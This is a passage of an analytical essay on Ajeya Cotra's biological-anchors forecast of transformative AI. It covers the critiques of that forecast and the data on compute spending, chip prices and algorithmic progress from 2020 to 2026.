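No model had yet learned to learn in this way, and Cotra used the example of learning an unfamiliar video game to explain why that was unsurprising. A person needs several hours of play to get good at a new game. She assumed a horizon of one hour and guessed that the model would need to be between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. On these assumptions, training would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, more than anyone would pay for a program that learns video games.

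She also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. Developers could reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, instead of waiting for the results. They could also train it on short steps of reasoning, have it string many together to solve a hard problem, and then train it to reach the same answer directly. Or skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. Since she couldn't say how much any of this would shorten the horizon, she split the range of horizons into three and treated each part as a separate anchor.

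### The six anchors

The table uses the report's own medians and weights because later summaries differ. Epoch AI's summary, for example, gives 10³² FLOP for the short horizon and 10³⁷ FLOP for the long one, with slightly different weights.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computing a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
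| Neural network, short horizon | Each example lasts from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each example lasts from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Each example lasts from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computing of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
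| None of these | Training takes more than the evolution anchor allows | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She then ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. That training run cost only about $1 million. If so little computing were enough, she argued, some company would already have built transformative AI, or at least made a lot of money from something close to it. She also reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which raised the median to 10²⁸.

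For the genome anchor, Cotra replaced the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters with 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome, and assumed that each training example lasts between one and 32 years. The idea is that researchers might search, as evolution did, for a compact recipe that grows into a brain. She was sceptical because, if the approach worked, the model that learns video games would cost only $2 million or $3 million to train, and somebody would probably have trained it already.

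The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that around 10²¹ creatures were alive at any moment and that the average one had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she put at 10⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying the three figures gives the report's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP, though Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ in a later essay. The estimate excludes the computation needed to simulate the world the animals evolved in.

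Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the approach that would work with the least computation. She was therefore 80% confident that the long-horizon estimate or less would be enough computation, and 90% confident that the evolution estimate would be. She chose the weights by judgement and said that others might reasonably choose differently.

### From computing to dates

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra made three more forecasts. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling about a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also expected the compute needed for training to halve every two to three years as methods improved, up to a total reduction of between one and five orders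 of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

The forecast for better algorithms had the least evidence. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match the performance of a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise the training of something nobody has built yet.

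In a rough calculation for 2050, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the richest project could spend 1% of American GDP, or about $500 billion, which would buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. If methods had halved the requirement every three years since 2020, they would be about 1,000 times better, so this computation would be equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the medians of the four lowest anchors and far less than those of the other two. However, each anchor is a wide range around its median, so even the lowest ones might require more computation than this.

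When Cotra combined the full ranges, she got a 10% chance that the training run would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Half of the remaining 20% or so comes from the last row of the table, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough.

These are probabilities that somebody could afford the computing. Cotra expected them to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near future, because a project also needs data, testing and perhaps regulatory approval. She expected them to understate it in the distant future, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. She judged that the two errors roughly cancelled out and rounded her median for transformative AI to 2050. In 2022 she brought it forward to 2040.

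### How much does such a wide range settle?

Matthew Barnett admired the report, but argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that the report should not change many people's minds. Before reading it, he thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he thought much the same afterwards. Cotra's combined distribution gives a meaningful probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. But she used single estimates for computing prices, budgets and algorithmic progress, so the final dates don't reflect her uncertainty about them.

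This objection is stronger than it may look, because the trends affect the forecast date more in Cotra's model than in earlier forecasts. If falling chip prices are the only trend, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by 8.3 years. If budgets also grow and methods improve, the same error shifts it by less than three years until spending reaches its limit, and by about four years after that. The date therefore depends more on the assumed growth rates, which Cotra had studied least and for which she gave no range.

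Barnett also thought Cotra was too optimistic about hardware. He cited an estimate that price-performance had recently doubled only every 3.5 years, and gave an 80% chance that computing would reach her milestones later than she forecast. Cotra had considered this slowdown, but was reluctant to project ten slow years over the next fifty when the faster trend had lasted much longer. One reader of his critique replied that AI developers buy specialised chips, which could fall in price faster than computing in general. Another pointed out that adding uncertainty to the model makes early dates more likely as well as late ones.

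Both readers were right. Epoch AI's measurements for graphics chips up to 2021 matched Cotra's assumption, and AI chips improved even faster from 2023 to 2025. Prices rose in 2026, but one bad year is not enough to support a forecast of decades of slow progress. Barnett was therefore wrong about the direction of the error but right that the dates should have been more uncertain.

### Does the result depend on Moore's law?

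The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat the whole of animal evolution. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he never fully understood this objection. He agreed that the model assumes Moore's law will continue, but said it also assumes that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that given those assumptions it is still useful for calculating a date.

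The comparison with a meteor is too generous, because there is little reason to expect a meteor this century but good reason to expect chip prices to fall more slowly at some point. One of Barnett's readers calculated that if the cost of a chip factory kept doubling every four years, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output. Factory costs have risen more slowly than that, and each new factory also produces more computing. Still, Cotra's forecast for the end of the century requires chips to keep improving for decades beyond anything the industry has planned.

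Moore's law matters less for her median date. Between AlphaStar and the hypothetical project of 2050, spending on a training run rises about 500,000-fold, chips become about 4,000 times cheaper and methods improve 1,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips contribute less than a third of the combined increase. If chip prices had stopped falling in 2025, the 2050 budget would be worth 2 × 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms, enough for the median of the short-horizon anchor but about 150 times too little for that of the medium-horizon anchor. So nostalgebraist was largely right about the dates late in the century but only partly right about 2052.

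Nostalgebraist also briefly noted that Cotra had based her forecast of how fast methods would improve on very little evidence, which turned out to be the critique's most useful point. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three later estimates for language models, in which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, rather than every two to three years as Cotra had assumed.

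### Twenty watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky rejected the anchors altogether. The human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless. Yudkowsky argued that they also use computation very differently, and that people take the comparison of computation seriously only because they know less about it.

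He thought the date depended on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of only the first. In his view, a wide probability distribution doesn't help, because adding error bars to an irrelevant number doesn't make it relevant.

The analogy proves less than Yudkowsky wanted. The earliest computers could draw 20 watts, decades before any computer could hold a conversation, so power was not what held AI back, whereas computing plausibly was. Epoch AI points out in defence of Cotra's approach that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on much faster machines. That is a good reason to expect the date to depend on computing, but Yudkowsky's narrower objection still stands, because it gives no reason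 to think the necessary amount has anything to do with neurons.

He also predicted that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and don't forget the ones they find. He suggested that in 1960 the only known way to produce a mind might have been to rerun evolution on an impossibly large computer. By 2020 researchers could train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. That had cut the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, and he saw no reason for it to be the last such reduction.

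Cotra had assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two or three years, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving could represent this kind of progress. Projected backwards, it implied that methods had improved only about 50-fold since 2006. He found it hard to believe that anyone could reproduce the AI of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times as much computing. This simple check deserved more attention than it got, because it cast doubt on the figure that later proved most badly wrong and anyone could have made it in 2020.

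Yudkowsky's other technical guess did worse. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model and trained with the techniques of the time, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Nobody has tested that exact claim, because developers have since changed the training a good deal. But by late 2026 AI models were far more capable than GPT-4, even though developers still trained them by gradient descent and used much less computing than a brain-sized model would need.

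### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, complained in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions the report doesn't make. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous network, and argued that by then somebody would have done so or found a cheaper method. She never assumed that they would build it that way. On this reading, her dates are a soft upper limit, partly because the new methods that Yudkowsky expected could make transformative AI arrive earlier.

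Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. In another of his essay's imaginary conversations, Open Philanthropy argues that if the big network would work, Cotra's estimate is a useful upper limit, and if it wouldn't, he has no grounds for saying that her dates are too late. He admitted that there was "some justice to that". He then separated his claim that the method provides almost no information about the date from his expectation, held for unrelated reasons, that AI would arrive sooner.

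Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's underlying disagreement was about whether the brute-force route would work at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. Karnofsky, whose view has held up better since, thought that something not too different from GPT-3 probably would, given enough computing power and a few decades of improvements.

Karnofsky's defence makes the report less useful for planning, because an upper limit of 2052 is compatible with transformative AI in 2027, 2035 or 2050. He accepted this, and wrote that people who expected AI soon for other reasons would find nothing in the report to change their minds. But Cotra also called her dates a rough central estimate, and most readers took them that way. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, later than hers, because he thought predictions of such a large change should meet a higher standard of proof. That caution makes sense when judging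 whether AI will ever transform the economy, but it is less helpful for choosing a date, since being 20 years late can do as much harm as being 20 years early.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also argued about Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's 2050 was exactly 30 years after her report, and suspected that she had unconsciously adjusted her assumptions until the answer sounded reasonable. Karnofsky replied that people who used the same model had medians anywhere from under 15 years to 40. He added that "a few decades" had been quite a good forecast in recent decades, and that if AI arrived when Yudkowsky seemed to expect it, Moravec's early dates would look impressive. The point about Moravec is fair, but the range of medians also supports Yudkowsky's case, because if careful people can get such different answers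 from one model, most of the answer comes from the assumptions they put into it.

### Which height on the line?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, states the threshold problem more generally in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* Extending a steady line by a year or two often works, but it doesn't show what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height, which is usually what people want to know. The institute's example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity falls smoothly as developers add computing, but nobody could have calculated in advance how low it had to go before a model could play chess well, so developers had to train the model to find out.

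The same objection applies to every forecast based on a cost curve, and biological anchors are an attempt to answer it. Cotra couldn't observe how much computing transformative AI needs, so she used quantities from nature to make several estimates. Biology can't settle whether those estimates are right, because that is a question about AI.

Developers have since trained models with much more compute, which allows a partial check of the report. According to the growth rates that Astral Codex Ten cites, effective compute has risen about elevenfold a year. Starting from roughly 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, that comes to about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2026, which is already past the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸. AI has proved famous theorems, but the world economy is not growing ten times as fast, so that median was probably too low for what Cotra meant by transformative. The short-horizon median, 10³¹, is still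 about 100 times higher than the 2026 level. At the current pace, developers would reach it around 2028 and the medium-horizon median, the most heavily weighted of the six, around 2031. Until then, nobody can say whether she put those medians in the right places.

### What went wrong? The dispute of 2026

In early 2026 Alexander returned to the report, whose median he now considered about twenty years too late. He concluded that the framework was sound but that one bad figure had ruined the result. Cotra had been close on chip prices and company spending, which he considered impressive for a forecast made before the boom. The bad figure was for better methods, which she expected to contribute about 30% a year but which contributed about 200%.

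In the simplified model from earlier, if the computation needed halves every three years, as Cotra assumed, the medium-horizon training run becomes affordable in about 2046. If methods improve threefold a year instead and nothing else changes, the date is 2032. This supports Alexander, but reaching 2032 requires methods to improve more than 500,000-fold, and Cotra allowed at most 100,000-fold for any anchor. With that limit the date is about 2036, and with a limit of 1,000-fold it is about 2044. A forecaster in 2020 who had corrected only the rate might therefore still have predicted a date that was far too late. For the date to be 2032, Cotra must also have been wrong about the limit, and nobody yet knows what the true limit is.

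Alexander also defended the odd mixture of anchors. He argued that the very high and very low ones cancel out, and that the median would barely move if Cotra had used only the medium-horizon anchor. One critic answered that this makes things worse. Suppose a government economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, but the forecast includes a 10% chance that aliens will arrive with new technology and a 10% chance that the Second Coming will end work. Even if the two cancel out, nobody should trust the economist's other figures. The critic thought the nematodes were a similar reason to distrust Cotra's method, because it treats the computing that worms do as evidence when that computing has no obvious connection with how people came to be intelligent.

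Averaging rough guesses can work well, as the critic acknowledged. If an estimate is the product of five numbers and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. The method fails if one of the numbers has nothing to do with the question, because its error could be any size. Cotra weighted the anchors to allow for uncertainty about which is right, but she assigned only 10% probability to all of them being too low and almost none to all of them being too high.

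Alexander has the better argument about the median, which rests mainly on the medium-horizon anchor, but the critic has the better argument about the rest of the distribution, because the probabilities at either end depend much more on the unusual anchors. People who had to decide whether to prepare for transformative AI by 2030 needed the early end. The report gave only about an 8% chance by that date, which many well-informed people now take seriously. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for the growth rates, and Barnett made the same complaint.

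The critic's other argument concerned reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers can make these models more capable by giving them more time to think, as well as by training them with more compute. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The critic saw extra thinking time as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted, and as a change to the relationship between training compute and capability that Cotra relied on. Alexander considered the change real but small beside the twelve or so orders of magnitude that Cotra's model has to cover.

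Cotra came close to predicting reasoning models. One of her ways of shortening the horizon was to train a model on short steps of reasoning, let it combine many of them and then teach it to imitate the result. This is a fair outline of how developers improved reasoning models, so it is hard to see them as a refutation of her framework. But she expected such methods to work better in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and wrote that a more accurate version of her forecasting model would make short horizons more likely over time. The version she used did not include this, which is another reason her dates were late.

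Alexander thought events had ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and has not transformed the world. He seems to have confused two kinds of horizon. The research organisation METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs for each training example. Developers train language models mostly by having them predict the next word, which is about as short a horizon as possible, yet the resulting models can often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day. This supports the short-horizon anchor, since it suggests that skills learned on short examples carry over to long tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also train their models on longer tasks. But if the short-horizon anchor is right, Cotra set her threshold too high as well as underestimating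 how fast methods would improve, so both figures needed correcting.

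## What drove AI progress from 2020 to 2026, and what hardware prices still tell forecasters

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year. Cotra's long-run assumptions implied growth of about 2.5-fold a year, but it has grown about elevenfold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips accounted for only about a seventh of that growth. Most of it came from bigger budgets and better methods, which have much shorter and messier records than the price of computing.

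### Where the growth came from

A developer can increase the effective compute of a training run in four ways: spend more on chips, buy chips that do more for each dollar, run them for longer, or use better methods. These gains multiply. According to Astral Codex Ten, the first three together raised the compute of the largest training runs 3.6-fold a year, and better methods tripled what developers got from that compute each year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. The figures come from Epoch AI, via a 2025 review in which John Crox compared an earlier forecast with what had happened since.

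If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, bigger budgets and longer runs must account for the remaining factor of 2.6 (3.6 ÷ 1.4). Because the rates multiply, logarithms give a fair comparison of their shares.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods and data | 3.0-fold | 46% |
| Bigger budgets and longer runs | 2.6-fold | 40% |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 14% |

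Epoch AI's newer estimate for chips, 1.49-fold a year, raises their share to about a sixth. Crox put the growth in spending at about 2.5-fold a year, so on these figures longer training runs contributed little. They couldn't contribute for long anyway, because a run that took several years would finish behind one that started later with better chips and methods.

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, nearly twelve orders of magnitude less than Cotra's most heavily weighted threshold. Effective compute takes 12 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 10.7-fold a year, and 22 years at 3.6-fold, the rate that Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had forecast. Chips improving 1.4-fold a year would take 82 years to provide the same growth on their own.

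Crox puts the forecast growth rate at about 2.5-fold a year and the measured rate at about 12-fold. The measured rates differ only slightly, because Crox multiplied a slightly higher estimate of physical compute growth by the same threefold gain from methods. The difference in forecast rates matters more. At 2.5-fold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years from 2020, which matches Cotra's median of 2050. Her long-run assumptions about spending, chip prices and methods also support the lower rate, since together they give growth of 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year. She did expect spending to rise faster before 2025, which would raise the average. But Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth of physical compute, so its use as the forecast rate may be a mistake.

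### Crox's update of Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. He asked when AI would be able to do every task people were paid for in 2020. A task counts once businesses could profitably hand it over to AI within a year, whether or not they do. Crox gives the model's original date as about 2040.

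Crox first replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, which moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He then lowered the compute requirement. Davidson had assumed that AI able to do all tasks would need about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 1% of them. Crox guessed that the best models of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated the requirement from that starting point. This reduced it from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which by itself would have moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and averaging over faster and slower scenarios gave 2030.

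Alexander credits the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but they account for only about half of the change. The rest comes from Crox's guess about how much AI could already do, which he varied between 1% and 10%. His threshold still has a weak foundation, but unlike estimates of the computing done by nematodes, it is a claim about AI that people can test. Testing it will get easier as AI takes over more of the work.

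### How fast do methods improve?

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes two ways to estimate algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of ability. One is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a single statistical model to many AI systems, relating their ability to their compute and release date. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used both methods. The essay gives that figure's 95% confidence interval as 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

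The range is so wide partly because good data are scarce. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and models soon reach the top score on any one test. A trend line fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply that efficiency improves fivefold in a month, or 240-million-fold in a year.

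Statistical models avoid this problem but need stronger assumptions. One relies on the false assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate badly in either direction, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest estimates. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and draws a separate line for the compute needed to reach each level of ability. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each line falls 60-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every two months. Its forecast for the following year is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

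These figures measure how quickly developers can match an ability that some model already has. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, because a small model can learn from the output of a large one. An early example of this technique, called distillation, kept 97% of a language model's performance using 3% of the original training compute. Distillation only works once someone has trained the large model, so a forecaster who wants a date for the first transformative AI can't simply use the catch-up rate.

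Epoch AI's essay estimates that AI methods become about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, though its author admits that the numbers might change from one day to the next. The estimate includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length, which most studies cover poorly. The author finds the estimate odd because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet tenfold progress a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. The author suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, which developers now filter carefully, generate partly with other models and pay experts to write.

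*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical. It estimates that, apart from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improvements in the core learning methods have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Cotra assumed the same rate for all methods. On this view, she was roughly right about the core methods but wrong to leave out nearly everything else that makes a training run more productive.

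The article's main example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. The author, who has never trained a language model, guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, software better suited to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. If these guesses are right, cheaper hardware accounts for 28% of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

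The article also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a new chip processes numbers with fewer bits efficiently, and engineers adapt their training methods to use them. The developer may call the saving algorithmic progress, while a hardware analyst records it as an improvement in FLOP per dollar. Multiplying the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress then counts the saving twice.

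### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small networks with and without the main improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most reduced compute by less than half. Together, the improvements reduced it 7.9-fold, including the gain from switching to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7-fold, which overstates their combined effect.

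The missing gains seem to depend on the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's essay, the Transformer in these experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied its advantage by about 2.6. If that pattern continued while training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, the advantage would grow about 1.7-fold a year without any new invention. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would record this as steady algorithmic progress, while one who used an early Transformer would record almost none, because later refinements to the design saved about the same fraction of compute at every size.

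In 2022, developers corrected how they divide compute between larger networks and more training text, and the benefit of this correction also grew with scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and the 2022 correction.

This is a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the training runs of 2023 were at least a million times larger. Epoch AI's essay extends the same comparison to 10²³ FLOP and gets a gain of more than 20,000-fold, about six times the paper's total. The experiments also didn't test better data or post-training. But the basic finding is plausible, because other researchers had already suspected that some designs gain more from scale than others.

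It matters to forecasters because if developers get much of their apparent algorithmic progress by running old inventions on more chips, that progress will slow when they stop adding chips. Cheaper chips would also account for more than a seventh of progress, because they provide about a quarter of the growth in physical compute on a logarithmic scale, and so about a quarter of any algorithmic gain that depends on that growth.

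### The acceleration of 2024

AI also began to improve faster at a time when the growth of training compute did not speed up. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into an index of ability, and examined the 17 models that set a new record on it between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The 90% confidence intervals are March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change and 1.3- to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. Two joined lines fit the records better than one straight line, but Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve that steepens over time, which might fit just as well.

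According to rough estimates in the same data, GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. Had compute grown 3.6-fold a year, GPT-5 would have used about 22 times as much. Yet GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, with a 50% success rate, compared with about five minutes for GPT-4. METR calls this task length a model's time horizon.

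Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Chip prices began falling faster in mid-2024, but developers did not use the savings to make GPT-5's training run 22 times as large as GPT-4's, so cheaper training compute explains little of the acceleration. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, which is another reason to think the estimate of threefold a year may now be too low.

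### A forecast of under 1% by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argued that human-level AI would remain far too expensive to run. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest, whose judges put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%.

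They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that does nearly all valuable work, at scale, for no more than about $25 an hour. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The last row of steps in the table below combines five of the ten.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Estimated chance |
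|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation, caution, war, pandemics and depressions don't stop it | 38% |
| All of these | 0.4% |

The lowest estimate, 16%, came from the price of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that a neuron does as much computation as a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons, and that it computes even when it doesn't fire. They therefore estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. Nvidia's H100 chip delivers about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in practice, and they assumed it could be rented for $2.50 an hour, about half the lowest price they could find in May 2023. One artificial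 worker would need 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expected chips to become about 38 times more cost-effective over 15 years, which would still leave the worker hundreds or thousands of times too expensive.

Their price for the H100 has held up very well, since typical rents in 2026 were about $2.35 to $2.74 an hour. Their forecast of chip improvement, about 27% a year, was too low for 2023 to 2025, when Epoch AI measured 49%. Even if that faster rate lasted 15 years, chips would improve only about 400-fold, far short of the at least 100,000-fold reduction they thought necessary.

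The threshold was the bigger problem. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, at about two operations per parameter. At four tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, it needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The paper's lowest figure for the brain is more than 300 million times higher. DeepSeek-V3 can't do most jobs, and newer models produce far more text while they reason, but even a model that needed 10,000 times as much computing could in principle run on three H100s for about $8 an hour. In late 2026, AI did a good deal of skilled intellectual work for far less than $250,000 an hour.

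Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more than 99% sure that if cheap AGI existed by 2043, it would use far less computing than their estimate for the brain. But they thought it would have to use less than a thousandth as much, and gave that a chance of no more than 20%. They also expected AI to learn slowly. People take 20 to 30 years to master a skilled job, and an AI that learned the same way, on hardware that arrived shortly before 2043, would not be ready until about 2073. Developers have avoided much of that delay by training models on text and on many simulated tasks at once.

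If a reader in 2026 raised the chance of affordable running costs from 16% to 90%, the total would rise only to about 2%. Raising the chances for algorithms, learning speed, and chips and power to 90% as well would give 15%. Even if all four were certain, the estimates for robots and disruptions would limit the total to 23%. The price of computing therefore mattered less to the paper's conclusion than to its argument. The paper's doubts about physical work also look much stronger than its doubts about computing, since robots still lag far behind with 17 years left until 2043.

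### When spending stops growing

Cheaper chips contribute a small share of growth now because spending is rising so fast, but spending can't keep rising at this rate for much longer. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guest, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, discuss more than $10 trillion of investment in AI by the end of the decade. Spread over five years, $10 trillion is $2 trillion a year. If annual spending grew 2.6-fold each year from that level, it would exceed world economic output within five years.

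Once budgets level off, physical compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, which is about 1.4-fold a year instead of about 3.55-fold. At the faster rate, a 2,000-fold increase takes six years, so developers could achieve one between 2022 and 2028. The next would take until about 2050 at the slower rate. Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations describe this situation, in which budgets are fixed and developers wait for prices to fall.

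The slowdown may be milder than that. Chipmakers' profit margins would probably shrink if demand stopped rising. If those margins make up 60% of what a training system costs, removing them would save a little under three years, but only once. The largest companies would probably also keep growing with the economy. If their budgets grew by 10% a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. But chipmakers fund research from their sales, and each improvement has taken more researchers than the last, so flat spending on chips could slow the fall in prices.

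How much this delays AI depends on whether researchers keep finding better methods without more compute. The table assumes that effective compute reaches about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026 and that spending stops growing in 2028. The last column shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

| After 2028 | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time for a tenfold gain | Median reached |
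|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 10.7-fold | 1 year | about 2031 |
| Spending stops growing, methods improve as before | 4.2-fold | 1.6 years | about 2034 |
| Spending stops growing, methods slow in proportion to compute | 1.9-fold | 3.7 years | about 2041 |

In the last row, growth in effective compute depends entirely on chip prices. It would stop if chips stopped getting cheaper, and a price rise like that of 2026 would make effective compute shrink.

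*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, to OpenAI's research compute, which also grew exponentially. The paper assumes that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and derives that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if one halves, the other does too. As a check, it compares small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. On a logarithmic scale, the relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top.

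One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. It predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the earlier trend implies. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies, because more of its improvement has to come after the slowdown. The forecast assumes that chips keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate, so a slower fall in prices would lengthen both delays.

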